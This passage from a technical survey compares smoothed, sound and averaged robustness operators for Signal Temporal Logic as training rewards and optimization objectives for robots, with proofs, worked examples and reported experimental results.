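At k = 1, no version gives the two runs different signs, so none can be used to test for success. All of them still rank the original run higher, which is what training requires. Soundness matters less if an engineer trains on a smoothed score but measures success with the exact one. It matters more when an optimizer stops at the first plan with a positive score, or when the reward includes a bonus for one.

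Welikala and colleagues also write out the gradient. Each operator passes a share of the gradient to each of its subformulas, and the shares multiply from one level of the formula to the next. With log-sum-exp at k = 10, the original run's obstacle margin at step 2 gets 87 percent of the gradient. The goal margin gets 6 percent at step 4 and 2 percent at step 3, and almost all of the remaining 5 percent goes to the obstacle margins at steps 1 and 3. The robot's last two actions, which had no gradient under the exact score, now have a small one.

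### Computing the gradient quickly

Training repeats this calculation many thousands of times. STLCG, the software library that preceded STLCG++, went through the trajectory backwards one step at a time, as a recurrent network would. Kapoor and colleagues replaced this with a masking method borrowed from transformers, the neural networks behind large language models. For an "eventually" or "always", the program copies the list of scores into a table with one column for each starting time. It masks every entry outside that column's time window with a very low number for a maximum or a very high number for a minimum. It then calculates each column's maximum or minimum, handling all the columns at once.

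On a graphics processor, this cut the median computation time by around 95 percent in JAX and 85 percent in PyTorch, two common software frameworks, for six formulas and trajectories of up to 512 steps. It uses more memory, because the table grows with the square of the trajectory's length and "until" needs a third dimension. On an ordinary processor, the JAX version took more than nine times as long as the old method to compute "until".

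Masking also removes an error that arises when a program computes the weighted average step by step. Log-sum-exp gives the same result whether a program combines all the numbers at once or one after another, but an average of averages differs from the average of the whole. At k = 10, the weighted-average maximum of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 is 0.257, but a program that combines the numbers one after another gets 0.250 if 0.3 comes first and 0.276 if 0.3 comes last. Such a program also shrinks the gradient for the numbers it processes first.

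If the edges of the mask are also soft, an optimizer can adjust the formula's time limits along with the plan. In one test, Kapoor and colleagues required a robot to stay in a region for part of its run. The optimizer cut the required stay from 68 to 47 percent of the run, even though part of its objective favoured longer stays. Adjustable time limits are useful for fitting a formula to data, but in a reward they would let training make the task easier.

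### Raising k during training

Kapoor and colleagues recommend starting with a small k and raising it during training, which is called temperature annealing. The small k spreads the gradient so that many margins influence the plan early on, and the large k makes the score close to exact by the end.

Annealing k is easy when an optimizer recomputes the score at every update, but in model-free learning it changes the reward while the agent is learning. The original five-step run scores −1.03 at k = 1 and 0.086 at k = 10 under log-sum-exp, so a critic trained to predict the early scores mispredicts the later ones. Algorithms that reuse old episodes would also have to store the margins and recompute the rewards each time k changes. These complications are hard to justify when the algorithm doesn't use the gradient of the score.

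### Policies trained through the formula

Recent work on policy training mostly uses smoothed scores with derivatives taken through a model, which is the setting that suits them best. *Clustering-based Recurrent Neural Network Controller synthesis under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) trains a recurrent policy this way. It simulates the policy from many starting states with known equations of motion, averages the robustness, subtracts a penalty for control effort, and backpropagates the result through the whole trajectory. *GradSTL* (2025) provides a smooth score as a general-purpose training loss and an algorithm for computing the score's derivative with respect to any state variable.

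*Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* points out that this approach avoids part of the memory problem. Backpropagation through time works on the whole sequence of actions, so the reward need not be Markovian, although the policy may still need memory.

Smoothed robustness can also steer a policy after training. A diffusion policy generates a trajectory by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps, and the gradient of the smoothed robustness score can push each step towards satisfying a formula. *Diverse Controllable Diffusion Policy with Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) uses a differentiable score for this kind of guidance. When Kapoor and colleagues tried such guidance on trajectories of 80 steps, 52 percent of the samples satisfied one formula and 62.5 percent satisfied another. Guidance alone can therefore often fail, even when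 the formula is known and the gradient of the smoothed score is exact.

Comparisons with model-free learning have had mixed results. The policies that Zheng and colleagues trained with a differentiable simulator, described earlier, mostly beat reinforcement learning. Meng and colleagues also compared TGPO, which is model-free, with a policy trained by backpropagation through known dynamics and a smoothed score. TGPO's success rate was on average 31.6 percent better than that of the best competing method. A good gradient helps, but it only describes how small changes to a plan affect the score. If the plan has to reverse the order in which it visits two regions, small changes may lower the score before they raise it. TGPO avoids this problem by searching over schedules separately.

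### Newer operators

Two papers from 2026 try to remove the dependence on window length. Kogkalidis wanted to keep the gradient of log-sum-exp, which gives every moment a share, without letting the score drift as time passes. His solution is mellowmax, an operator already known in reinforcement learning. It divides the sum by the number of terms before taking the logarithm:

(1/k) log( (e^{ka₁} + … + e^{ka_m}) / m )

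The minimum again comes from negating the margins, applying the smooth maximum, and negating the result. If all the margins are 0.1, both operators return 0.1 whatever the window length. The robot that parks outside its goal therefore keeps a score of −0.1 however long it waits. Raising a margin never lowers the score. For a window of fixed length, the gradient is the same as log-sum-exp's.

But a score that doesn't depend on duration can still have the wrong sign. Suppose a robot keeps a metre of clearance for 99 steps and goes 10 cm into the obstacle for one. At k = 10, the mellowmax minimum is +0.36, because dividing by 100 reduces the collision's weight. An agent trained on this score would be penalized only lightly for short collisions in long episodes. Kogkalidis checks the operator's algebraic properties but trains no policies with it.

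Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026), in *SparseMax-∂STL*, prioritize soundness but point out that a sound score can still have a poor gradient. For example, if a robot goes 10 cm into an obstacle for one step and stays 10 cm clear of it for 100 others, the log-sum-exp minimum at k = 10 gives the collision only 7 percent of the gradient. The rest goes to the safe steps, and the collision's share shrinks the longer the robot waits near the obstacle.

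Their minimum chooses weights p₁ to p_m, which are never negative and add up to 1, so as to make

p₁a₁ + … + p_ma_m + (γ/2)(p₁² + … + p_m²)

as small as possible, and then subtracts γ/2 from the result. The first part favours putting all the weight on the smallest margin, and the squares favour spreading it out. Margins close to the minimum share the weight, while those beyond a threshold get exactly zero. With γ = 0.4, the conjunction of 0.3 and 0.1 gets weights of 0.25 and 0.75 and scores 0.075. With γ = 0.1, all the weight goes to the smaller number and the score is exactly 0.1.

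A matching smooth maximum also never exceeds the true maximum, so the whole score is sound. Each operator's error is at most γ/2 for any number of terms. The robot that keeps 10 cm of clearance for 100 steps scores about 0.05 with γ = 0.1, compared with −0.36 under log-sum-exp at k = 10. Errors still add up when operators are nested, but they no longer grow with the length of the operators' windows.

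Damera and colleagues tested the new operators on a simulated robot arm that hands a part to a person, and on a simple wheeled vehicle. They compared the operators with a version of log-sum-exp that was made sound by subtracting log m / k from its maximum and had the same worst-case error. As the arm's task grew from 10 to 80 seconds, the gradient's weight on the violating steps fell from 0.22 to 0.04 with log-sum-exp and stayed at 1 with the new operators. For the vehicle, an optimizer that required a positive uncorrected log-sum-exp score returned a path that violated the formula. With the new score, it returned a path that satisfied the formula with the required margin.

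The new minimum's concentrated gradient helps an optimizer repair a violation, but it removes the benefit that smoothing could offer a model-free agent. If one of two requirements is worse than the other by more than γ, the new minimum equals the exact minimum, so progress on the better requirement does not change the reward. This problem is called shadowing. The next section covers a proof about smooth conjunctions that limits how far any choice of operator can remove it.

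## Conjunctions that hide or trade requirements

The exact minimum gives a robot no reward for progress on any conjunct except the worst. Suppose the robot has to reach two places and misses the first by 2 m and the second by 1 m, for a score of −2. If it learns to reach the second place, the score stays at −2. Varnai and Dimarogonas call this problem shadowing. It is most severe when the conjuncts tie. If the robot misses both places by 1 m, it has to get closer to both in the same episode to raise its score, which makes improvements harder to find by exploration. Randomness reduces the problem a little, because the worst conjunct may differ from episode to episode.

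A replacement for the minimum affects the whole formula. Let A(ρ₁, …, ρ_M) be the operator for "and", where ρ₁ to ρ_M are the scores of the conjuncts. If "not" flips the sign, "or" has to be −A(−ρ₁, …, −ρ_M), and the two together determine "always" and "eventually". Varnai and Dimarogonas therefore study A alone. These are the properties they want it to have:

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Soundness | A is at least 0 exactly when every conjunct's score is at least 0 |
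| Idempotence | A(ρ, …, ρ) = ρ, so repeating a requirement changes nothing |
| Smoothness | A has a gradient everywhere, and the gradient has no jumps |
| Shadow-lifting | If all scores are equal and not zero, raising any one of them raises A |
| Boundedness | A lies between the smallest and the largest score |
| Scale-invariance | Multiplying all scores by the same positive number multiplies A by it |

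They also want the order of the conjuncts not to matter.

Shadow-lifting is a weaker requirement than its name suggests, because it applies only when the conjuncts' scores are tied. Log-sum-exp satisfies it, since each of M tied scores gets 1/M of the gradient, although Singh and Saha list it as failing. When the scores differ, log-sum-exp can still hide almost all progress on the higher-scoring conjunct.

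The list leaves out associativity, the rule that brackets don't matter, because idempotence and shadow-lifting together exclude it. If brackets didn't matter, idempotence would merge the equal scores in both (1, 1, 1 + ε) and (1, 1 + ε, 1 + ε), where ε is a small improvement. Both triples would reduce to 1 and 1 + ε and get the same result, but shadow-lifting requires a higher result for the second. An engineer who gives up associativity has to decide whether "A and B and C" is one conjunction of three parts or two nested conjunctions, because the scores differ.

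### Why no operator has every property

Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that A can't be sound, idempotent and smooth at once. Two conjuncts are enough to show it.

1. Hold ρ₂ at some positive value and let ρ₁ rise through zero. By soundness, A is negative until ρ₁ reaches zero and at least 0 from then on. Since A is continuous, A(0, ρ₂) = 0, however large ρ₂ is.
2. A therefore doesn't change along the line ρ₁ = 0 as ρ₂ grows from zero, so its derivative with respect to ρ₂ is 0 at the point (0, 0). By the same argument, its derivative with respect to ρ₁ is 0 there too.
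3. Close to a point, a smooth function changes by the sum of each derivative times its step. For a small ε, A(ε, ε) is therefore (0 + 0)ε = 0, apart from terms much smaller than ε.
4. Idempotence requires A(ε, ε) = ε, which is a contradiction.

Step 1 also limits how much any replacement can reduce shadowing. If one requirement is exactly at its limit and all the others hold, a continuous and sound operator must return 0 however large the other margins are, so shadowing is complete at the border between failure and success.

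The proof still works if a positive score must imply satisfaction but a negative score need not imply violation. A(0, ρ₂) then can't be positive, so neither partial derivative at (0, 0) can be positive, yet idempotence requires them to add up to 1. The proof fails if only negative scores must be reliable, because the plain average is smooth and idempotent, and it is never negative when all requirements hold.

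This explains a tradeoff between the smooth operators in the previous section. With the log-sum-exp minimum in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, positive scores are reliable, but the operator is not idempotent, so two scores of 0 combine to less than 0. The weighted average is idempotent, but its positive scores are unreliable.

Uzun, Elango and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures*, keep smoothness and full soundness and give up a little idempotence. For two positive scores a and b, their operator with equal weights is

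(ε² + a²b²)^{1/4} − √ε

where ε is a tiny constant, 10⁻⁸ in their examples. Two scores of 0.1 give 0.0999, which is almost idempotent, but two scores of 0.0001 give only about 0.00002. The operator goes flat right at the border, as step 2 of the proof requires. If any conjunct fails, the operator takes a kind of average over the failing conjuncts, and the satisfied ones get no gradient.

Uzun and colleagues compared a new operator with the smoothed score from *A Smooth Robustness Measure* on a path of nine waypoints, at least one of which had to lie inside a disc. With the smoothed score, the optimizer pulled only the second waypoint towards the disc, because it started nearest. A limit on the distance between waypoints kept it from reaching the disc, so the plan failed. With the new operator, the optimizer pulled the other waypoints too, and one of them reached the centre. The test used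 an "eventually" requirement, where the best margin hides the others as the worst margin does in a conjunction, and the optimizer had access to the equations of motion.

### Three replacements for the minimum

Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, average the conjuncts in two different ways:

A = ((1 + ρ₁) · … · (1 + ρ_M))^{1/M} − 1, if all scores are positive
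A = (min(ρ₁, 0) + … + min(ρ_M, 0)) / M, otherwise

As long as any requirement fails, the satisfied ones count as zero and can't offset the failure. Every failing requirement counts, so progress on any of them raises the score. Once all are satisfied, a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. Scores of 0.2 and 1 combine to 0.55, while two scores of 0.2 combine to 0.2. The combined score therefore no longer gives the size of disturbance that the trajectory can tolerate, because the weaker requirement still has a margin of only 0.2.

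(Varnai and Dimarogonas print the second line with the positive parts instead of the negative ones. This must be a misprint, because a failed conjunction would then score zero or more, and they list the operator as sound.)

The arithmetic-geometric mean is sound and idempotent, so it can't be smooth, and it is also discontinuous. With a goal score of 0.3, it is almost 0 when the obstacle score is just below zero and jumps to 0.14 when the obstacle score turns positive.

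Varnai and Dimarogonas designed an operator with all the properties in their list except full smoothness. They ask instead for weak smoothness: A must be continuous, and its gradient must be continuous wherever a single conjunct is the worst. Let ρ_min be the smallest score, and let dᵢ = (ρᵢ − ρ_min)/|ρ_min| be the relative distance of each score from it. With a constant ν,

A = ρ_min · (e^{−(1+ν)d₁} + … + e^{−(1+ν)d_M}) / (e^{−νd₁} + … + e^{−νd_M}), if ρ_min < 0
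A = (ρ₁e^{−νd₁} + … + ρ_Me^{−νd_M}) / (e^{−νd₁} + … + e^{−νd_M}), if ρ_min > 0

and A = 0 if ρ_min = 0. The second line is a weighted average that favours the smallest scores. The first line does the same after squeezing every score into the range between ρ_min and 0, so that satisfied requirements can't make the result positive.

Progress on a requirement raises the operator's output only up to a point. With ν = 3 and one score fixed at −1, raising the other score from −1 to −0.63 increases the output from −1 to −0.92. Raising it further lowers the output, to −0.97 when the second requirement is just met and −0.998 when it is met with a margin of 1. An agent stuck on the first requirement therefore loses reward by finishing the second.

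A different formula wouldn't avoid this. Varnai and Dimarogonas show that any operator A with all these properties must sometimes fall when a score rises. Suppose ρ₁ is close to zero and all other scores are positive. Boundedness keeps A between ρ₁ and 0 if ρ₁ is negative, and at or above ρ₁ if it is positive. The slope of A at zero is therefore at most 1 from below and at least 1 from above. Weak smoothness makes it exactly 1, so A is nearly equal to ρ₁. By scale-invariance, A also approaches −1 when ρ₁ stays at −1 and the other scores become very large. As those scores increase from a tie at −1, A starts at −1, rises because of shadow-lifting, and must then fall back toward −1.

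In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) checked the operator in the proof assistant Rocq. They built on *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (2024) and supplied missing parts of the proof of shadow-lifting. They also proved that the operator approaches the minimum as ν grows. In the limit, it becomes associative and loses shadow-lifting.

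Singh and Saha took the third way out and gave up soundness. Their operator, first published in Singh and Saha (2023), *STL-Based Synthesis of Feedback Controllers Using Reinforcement Learning*, is called SSS, for smoothened summation-subtraction. It starts from an identity for two numbers:

min(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂ − |x₁ − x₂|) / 2

For M conjuncts, they add up the scores, subtract a penalty for the spread δ between the largest and the smallest, and divide by M:

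A = (ρ₁ + … + ρ_M − δ · erf(μδ)) / M

The error function erf rises smoothly from 0 towards 1, so SSS subtracts almost nothing for small spreads and almost the full spread for large ones. Singh and Saha use μ = 0.3 and replace δ with a close smooth approximation. With a spread of 0.5, the penalty is 17 percent of the spread, so for small margins SSS is close to a plain average.

Here are the scores for the original run and the run that cuts the corner in the five-step example, followed by scores for three conjunctions of three parts each. When all parts of a conjunction have the same score, all four operators return that score.

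| Scores of the conjuncts | Minimum | Arithmetic-geometric mean | Varnai-Dimarogonas, ν = 3 | SSS, μ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.1 (original run) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 0.3, −0.2 (corner cut) | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.01 |
| −1, −1, −0.5 | −1 | −0.83 | −0.96 | −0.86 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 1 | 1.52 | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| −1, 3, 3 | −1 | −0.33 | −1.00 | 0.45 |

(Mehdipour and colleagues designed their mean for margins scaled to between −1 and 1, but the formula also accepts larger ones.)

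For scores of −1, 3 and 3, SSS gives (5 − 4 × 0.91)/3 ≈ 0.45, which is clearly positive even though one requirement fails by a full unit. Increasing μ doesn't fix this, because SSS approaches the minimum as its parameters grow only when there are two conjuncts, not in general as Singh and Saha write. With three or more, it approaches the average of the scores after the largest is replaced by the smallest, here (−1 − 1 + 3)/3 ≈ 0.33. Additional conjuncts make it easier to outweigh a failure. With ten, nine scores of 0.3 and one of −1 combine to 0.12 at μ = 0.3.

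Grouping the requirements differently can even change the sign of the score. The same three requirements score 0.45 under SSS as a single conjunction. If the engineer first combines the two satisfied requirements, SSS gives 3 for that pair, and combining that 3 with the remaining −1 gives −0.82.

SSS can also fall when a requirement's score rises. Once the spread exceeds about 1.8, raising the best requirement's score further adds more to the penalty than to the sum. For example, scores of 1, 1 and 3 give an SSS of 1.26, but scores of 1, 1 and 5 give only 1.12.

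### A trial with two goals

Varnai and Dimarogonas compared the minimum, the arithmetic-geometric mean and their own operator on a small simulated task. A robot that could move at up to 1 unit per second started midway between two discs of radius 0.2. For the first six seconds of a ten-second run, it always had to be able to count on visiting both discs within the next four seconds:

G[0,6]( F[0,4](in disc 1) ∧ F[0,4](in disc 2) )

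The target was a robustness of at least 0.05 with as little control effort as possible. With that margin, the discs are 1.11 units apart, slightly too far to cross in one second. This rules out one of two plausible plans, and a learner that settles on that plan never finds a feasible solution.

The learning method, called PI², tries random variations of a control signal and moves towards those with the lowest cost. The cost combined the control effort with a penalty for poor robustness. In some settings a feedback controller also guided the robot towards the right disc at the right time, using time-varying bounds like the funnels described earlier. Each setting had 25 runs, with these shares of feasible solutions:

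| Operator | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| Varnai-Dimarogonas, ν = 3 | 60% | 100% | 100% |

In successful runs, the new operator satisfied the task 20 to 25 percent sooner than the minimum. This comparison is fairest with guidance, where both operators succeeded every time. Without guidance, the comparison excludes the ten runs in which the new operator failed, and those runs may have been harder than the rest.

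The minimum found a feasible solution in 21 of 25 unguided runs, and the new operator did so in 15. If the two were equally reliable, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in nine, so the trial doesn't establish that the minimum is more reliable. It also provides no evidence that lifting the shadow helps an unguided agent find the right plan. The new operator's benefit was faster progress along a plan the agent had already found.

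Varnai and Dimarogonas suggest that the mean did badly because its value jumps, which PI² handles poorly, and because it rewards improvements so strongly that the learner moves quickly towards the infeasible plan. The experiment can't separate these causes. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the formula's "and", because each operator also determined how "always" and "eventually" combined the time steps.

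### Whether a reward needs the right sign

Singh and Saha argue that soundness is irrelevant to a reward. If an engineer writes a requirement that the robot cannot meet, such as an unreachable speed, training may still produce the desired behaviour even though the score never becomes positive. A relaxed requirement could produce the same behaviour with a positive score. The sign would then depend on how strictly the engineer wrote the formula, not on what the agent learned.

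They are right that the agent doesn't need to know where zero is. If the engineer subtracts 5 from the final score of every episode, the score is no longer sound, but in episodes of fixed length the best policy stays the same. When nothing is left to chance, the order in which the score ranks trajectories is enough. What matters is that the highest-scoring trajectory the robot can produce satisfies the formula. (When chance is involved, the size of the scores matters too, as a later section explains.)

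An operator that lets requirements offset each other can meet this condition if the requirements don't conflict. A one-legged hopping robot has to stay upright to move forward, so falling over doesn't help it meet either requirement. If one trajectory scores best on every requirement, any operator whose output never decreases when a score increases, including a plain average, ranks that trajectory first. This may partly explain why agents trained on SSS covered the most distance in Singh and Saha's tests on simulated robots, which a later section examines.

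The condition can fail when progress on one requirement means doing worse on another. For example, a robot might cut through the edge of the obstacle, going 20 cm inside it, and end up 50 cm deep in the goal. It might instead go around and finish with a 5 cm margin on both requirements. SSS gives the first run 0.07 and the second 0.05, so the agent learns to hit the obstacle. Under the other three operators, no failed conjunction can outrank a satisfied one. Singh and Saha warn that progress can outweigh safety in a plain sum, which is why they subtract the spread, but this penalty is small when the margins are small. They also prove aggregate soundness, which guarantees a negative score if the conjuncts' scores add up to less than zero. A plain average has the same guarantee, and the guarantee doesn't help if the sum is positive.

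Their example of an unreachable requirement also exposes a weakness in the sound operators. Suppose a car can get no closer to the required speed than a margin of −1, and it can either keep a clearance of 0.25 or drive 0.5 into an obstacle:

| Operator | Speed −1, clearance 0.25 | Speed −1, clearance −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −1 | −1 |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | −0.50 | −0.75 |
| Varnai-Dimarogonas, ν = 3 | −0.98 | −0.93 |
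| SSS, μ = 0.3 | −0.63 | −0.79 |

Under the minimum, the collision doesn't lower the reward because the speed requirement sets the minimum. The Varnai-Dimarogonas operator even gives the collision a higher reward than the safe run, since it rewards keeping the two scores close together. Only the mean and SSS score the safe run higher. Soundness separates successes from failures but doesn't rank the failures, which are the only outcomes available to an agent with an unreachable requirement.

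Singh and Saha give up soundness to keep smoothness, which they consider crucial for learning. They argue that without smoothness, small changes in a trajectory can change the reward abruptly and make training unstable. This is a good argument against measures with jumps, such as the arithmetic-geometric mean, but the minimum has only kinks. If every margin changes by at most 1 cm, the minimum also changes by at most 1 cm. An algorithm that samples its rewards never differentiates them, so of the three properties that can't all hold at once, smoothness is the easiest for it to give up.

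## Adding and averaging over time

"Always" takes a minimum over time steps, just as "and" takes a minimum over requirements, so improving any time step other than the worst doesn't change the score. A robot that stays 3 m from an obstacle except for one moment at 20 cm gets the same classical score as one that stays at 20 cm throughout. *Average based Robustness for Continuous Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2024) calls this dependence on a single moment "locality".

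Several other scores add or average over the trajectory, so that more time steps affect the result. However, high values at some steps can then offset low values at others. Suppose one robot has an obstacle margin of 0.2 at all five steps, and another has margins of 3, 3, 3, 3 and −0.5. The second robot hit the obstacle, but its average is 2.3, while the first robot's is 0.2.

### The plain average

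Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2016), in *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Discrete Average Space Robustness*, define "always" as this average. They keep the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "eventually". For "φ₁ until φ₂", they average φ₂'s score at each candidate time t′ with φ₁'s average score up to t′, then take the largest result.

In the five-step example, the original run has an average obstacle margin of 0.92 and a best goal margin of 0.3, so the conjunction scores 0.3. Cutting the corner causes a collision but lowers the average only to 0.86. The conjunction still scores 0.3, so an agent trained on this score would not be penalized for the collision. "Until" has a similar flaw. If a robot stops 1 m short of its goal and 2 m from the obstacle, "keep clear until at the goal" scores ½(2 − 1) = 0.5, although the robot never arrives.

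Lindemann and Dimarogonas note that a positive score does not imply satisfaction. Their controller therefore maximizes the average under separate constraints that keep every relevant margin at zero or above. It uses the average only to choose among trajectories that already satisfy the formula.

Lindemann and Dimarogonas averaged to make planning faster. They also fixed in advance the step at which each "eventually" has to come true, which makes the score of each temporal operator a linear function of the margins. For a linear system and a formula without "or", the controller then only has to solve a convex quadratic program, which solvers handle quickly. In a simulation, three robots had to stay inside a square and each visit two places repeatedly, with one to three seconds allowed for each visit. Planning took 0.076 seconds per step on average, while an existing tool based on integer variables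 had found no plan after 30 minutes. The resulting motion had a classical score of 0.324, compared with 0.005 when the controller only had to satisfy the formula. They did not run a controller that maximizes the classical score on this task, so the result doesn't show how much worst-case margin they lost by averaging.

A smaller example does show that drawback. A pump fills a leaking water tank, and the level has to be at least 1 during two 72-second periods, with a limit on the total amount pumped. The two periods contain 14 time steps.

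| Objective | Sum of the 14 margins | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|
| Classical score | 3.01 | 0.215 |
| Average, with constraints | 5.12 | 0 |

Since 3.01 is 14 times 0.215, the classical controller kept the level equally far above the limit at every step. The averaging controller stored more water overall and could tolerate a larger disturbance between 150 and 200 seconds, but it let the level fall to exactly 1 at 216 seconds, when any further loss would have violated the formula. Lindemann and Dimarogonas suggest the classical score for safety-critical systems and the average for systems whose requirements are mostly soft.

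### Why ordinary returns are averages too

A reinforcement learning agent rewarded with a margin at every step already maximizes an average of this kind. In episodes of fixed length without discounting, its return is the average margin times the number of steps. The sliding windows, funnels and tubes of earlier sections therefore all let a high margin at one step make up for a low one at another. Discounting changes the weights of the steps, but high margins can still outweigh a collision: with γ = 0.9, the colliding run above has a return of 9.99 and the safe run 0.82. The agent also has no separate constraint to rule out the collision, unlike the controller of Lindemann and Dimarogonas.

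One remedy, which needs no memory of earlier steps, is to clip each margin at zero before adding. For "always", the reward at each step is min(h(x), 0), so safe steps add zero and can't offset a collision. Without discounting, the safe run then has a return of 0 and the colliding run has a return of −0.5. For "eventually", the reward is max(h(x), 0), and the return is positive only if the robot gets inside the goal.

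The cut also removes useful information, because the agent gains nothing from extra clearance or from getting closer to a goal it hasn't reached. If an engineer adds the two rewards for a task with both requirements, time spent in the goal can again offset a collision.

### Averaged operators

*Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification* (Akazaki and Hasuo, 2015) keeps the standard operators and adds averaged versions of them, calling the extended language averaged STL. Every formula gets a positive score, which is never below zero, and a negative score, which is never above zero. With a single signed score, good and bad moments could cancel in the average, so a positive score would no longer prove that the formula is satisfied.

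For "eventually h(x) ≥ 0 between 0 and b", the positive score of the averaged operator is

(1/b) ∫₀ᵇ M⁺(τ) dτ

where M⁺(τ) is the best margin up to time τ, or zero if no margin has been positive yet. The score rises if the robot reaches the goal sooner or gets deeper into it. Leaving again costs nothing, because M⁺ never falls.

Akazaki and Hasuo illustrate this with an airbag that must open within 10 milliseconds of heavy braking. If the margin is −1 before it opens and 1 afterwards, the classical score is 1 whether it opens after 1 millisecond or after 9.99, but the averaged score is 0.9 in the first case and 0.001 in the second.

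Averaged "always" uses the lowest margin so far instead of the best. The colliding run has positive parts of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 0, so averaging over the five steps gives a positive score of 2.4, which only shows that the condition held for a while. Akazaki and Hasuo therefore keep the ordinary "always" for the required interval and add the averaged one for the time after it. In their example, a gearbox must stay in first gear for 50 milliseconds after shifting into it, and preferably for longer. They prove that a positive score for the combined formula implies a positive score for the original.

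They tested these formulas in falsification, the search for inputs that make a design fail. In a simulated car with an automatic gearbox, the search had to find throttle and brake inputs that put the car in fourth gear within four seconds. With the ordinary formula, all 20 attempts failed after 1,000 simulations each. The margin for "not in fourth gear" is either 1 or −1, so a shift after five seconds scored the same as no shift. With an averaged "always" from second 4 to second 10, an earlier shift gave a better score even when it came too late, and 17 of 20 attempts succeeded. In another test, the search had to keep the engine below 2,000 revolutions per minute for 40 seconds. Averaging raised the number of successes from 32 to 81 out of 100.

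These results bear on rewards more directly than most work with optimizers does. The search only samples scores, as a model-free agent does.

### Cumulative robustness

Haghighi and colleagues add margins up instead of averaging the best one so far. They also keep positive and negative parts separate. The positive score ρ⁺ follows these rules:

| Formula | Positive cumulative score ρ⁺ |
|---|---|
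| h(x) ≥ 0 | max(0, h(x)) |
| "and", "or" | minimum, maximum |
| "eventually φ" | sum of ρ⁺(φ) over the interval |
| "always φ" | minimum of ρ⁺(φ) over the interval |

The cumulative score changes only "eventually" and "until". In one example, a signal has to lie between 1 and 3 at some point within ten steps. Two signals both reach the middle of the range, so both have a classical score of 1. One soon leaves and gets a cumulative score of 2.5, while the other arrives earlier, stays longer and gets 7.5. Under the cumulative score, "eventually" therefore means "as soon as possible, and for as long as possible".

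Because "always" is still a minimum, the colliding run scores 0 and the safe run 0.2. Haghighi and colleagues show that ρ⁺ is positive exactly when the classical score is, but this holds only if the formula never puts "not" in front of "eventually". For "not", they swap the positive and negative scores and flip the sign, so "not eventually inside the obstacle" gets the sum of all the clearances. The colliding run then scores 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12, even though it fails. To avoid this, the engineer has to write "always outside the obstacle" instead.

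The effect of the sum depends on the rest of the formula. In the five-step example, the goal requirement scores 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 and the obstacle requirement scores 0.1. The conjunction takes the minimum, which is still 0.1, so staying longer at the goal would not raise the score.

Haghighi and colleagues compared the cumulative and classical scores in three control problems, using an optimizer that knows the equations of motion. In the first, two vehicles had to visit one of two regions, move on to a third and stay there, without hitting an obstacle or each other. Planning took 18.3 seconds with the cumulative score and 13.4 with the classical one. In the plotted paths, the vehicles reached their destinations sooner and stayed longer with the cumulative score.

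In the second problem, a position x had to visit the range from 2 to 4 and the range from −4 to −2 within every window of four steps. Both controllers did this. The cumulative one stayed longer in each range, while the classical one passed through and went beyond it three times.

For the third problem, Haghighi and colleagues added random noise to the same system and tested the controls they had already computed. The cumulative controls satisfied the formula in 44.9 percent of runs and the classical ones in 10.5 percent. They give a margin of error of 1 percent, which is too small for samples of 328 and 273 runs. Margins of about 5 and 4 percentage points would be realistic, but the gap between the two rates is far larger. Lingering in the region probably helped because the visit can still count if noise pushes the robot out at one step. They don't report the classical scores of the two noise-free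 trajectories, so it is unclear whether the classical optimizer had found the largest worst-case margin.

As a reward, ρ⁺ has the same weakness as a true-or-false reward, because every failed trajectory scores 0. The optimizer of Haghighi and colleagues avoids this problem by working in three stages. It raises the smoothed classical score until the formula holds, then raises the cumulative score, and finally lowers the control cost while keeping the cumulative score above a threshold. A reward could similarly use the classical score for failures and ρ⁺ for successes. Both go to zero at the border between failure and success, so the reward would not jump there.

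The engineer doesn't always want a long stay, since a delivery robot that lingers at the first door is late for the second. If time spent in a region is part of the task, the engineer can write it into the formula, either as an unbroken stay with "eventually always", or as a total. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) adds an operator for totals, such as "at least 20 minutes on the charger in the next hour". The operator compares the number of steps at which a condition holds with a threshold, and the paper gives it a sound robustness score.

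### Means that keep the right sign

The arithmetic-geometric mean of Mehdipour and colleagues, described earlier for conjunctions, also works over time steps. If any step violates an "always", the score is the sum of the negative margins divided by the number of steps, so the colliding run scores −0.5/5 = −0.1. For "eventually", a robot that reaches the goal scores the sum of the positive margins divided by the number of steps, which is proportional to the cumulative score. A robot that never reaches the goal gets a negative score that depends on all the margins, so a failing agent still gets guidance.

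Uzun and colleagues treat violations of "always" differently. They square the violations, take a power mean of the squares over all steps, with satisfied steps counting as zero, and then take the square root. Here are the results of all these rules for the two runs:

| Rule for "always" | 0.2 at every step | 3, 3, 3, 3, −0.5 | Does a positive score prove "always"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical minimum | 0.2 | −0.5 | yes |
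| Plain average | 0.2 | 2.3 | no |
| Averaged STL, positive score | 0.2 | 2.4 | no |
| Cumulative, positive score | 0.2 | 0 | yes |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | 0.2 | −0.1 | yes |
| Uzun and colleagues, exponent 1 | 0.2 | −0.22 | yes |

Averaging violations over time shrinks the penalty for brief ones. If the collision lasts one step out of 100, the arithmetic-geometric mean is −0.005. The operator of Uzun and colleagues gives −0.05 at exponent 1 and −0.32 at exponent 5, so a higher exponent penalizes brief violations more. The arithmetic-geometric mean also gives the same score to ten steps at 5 cm inside the obstacle as to one step at 50 cm.

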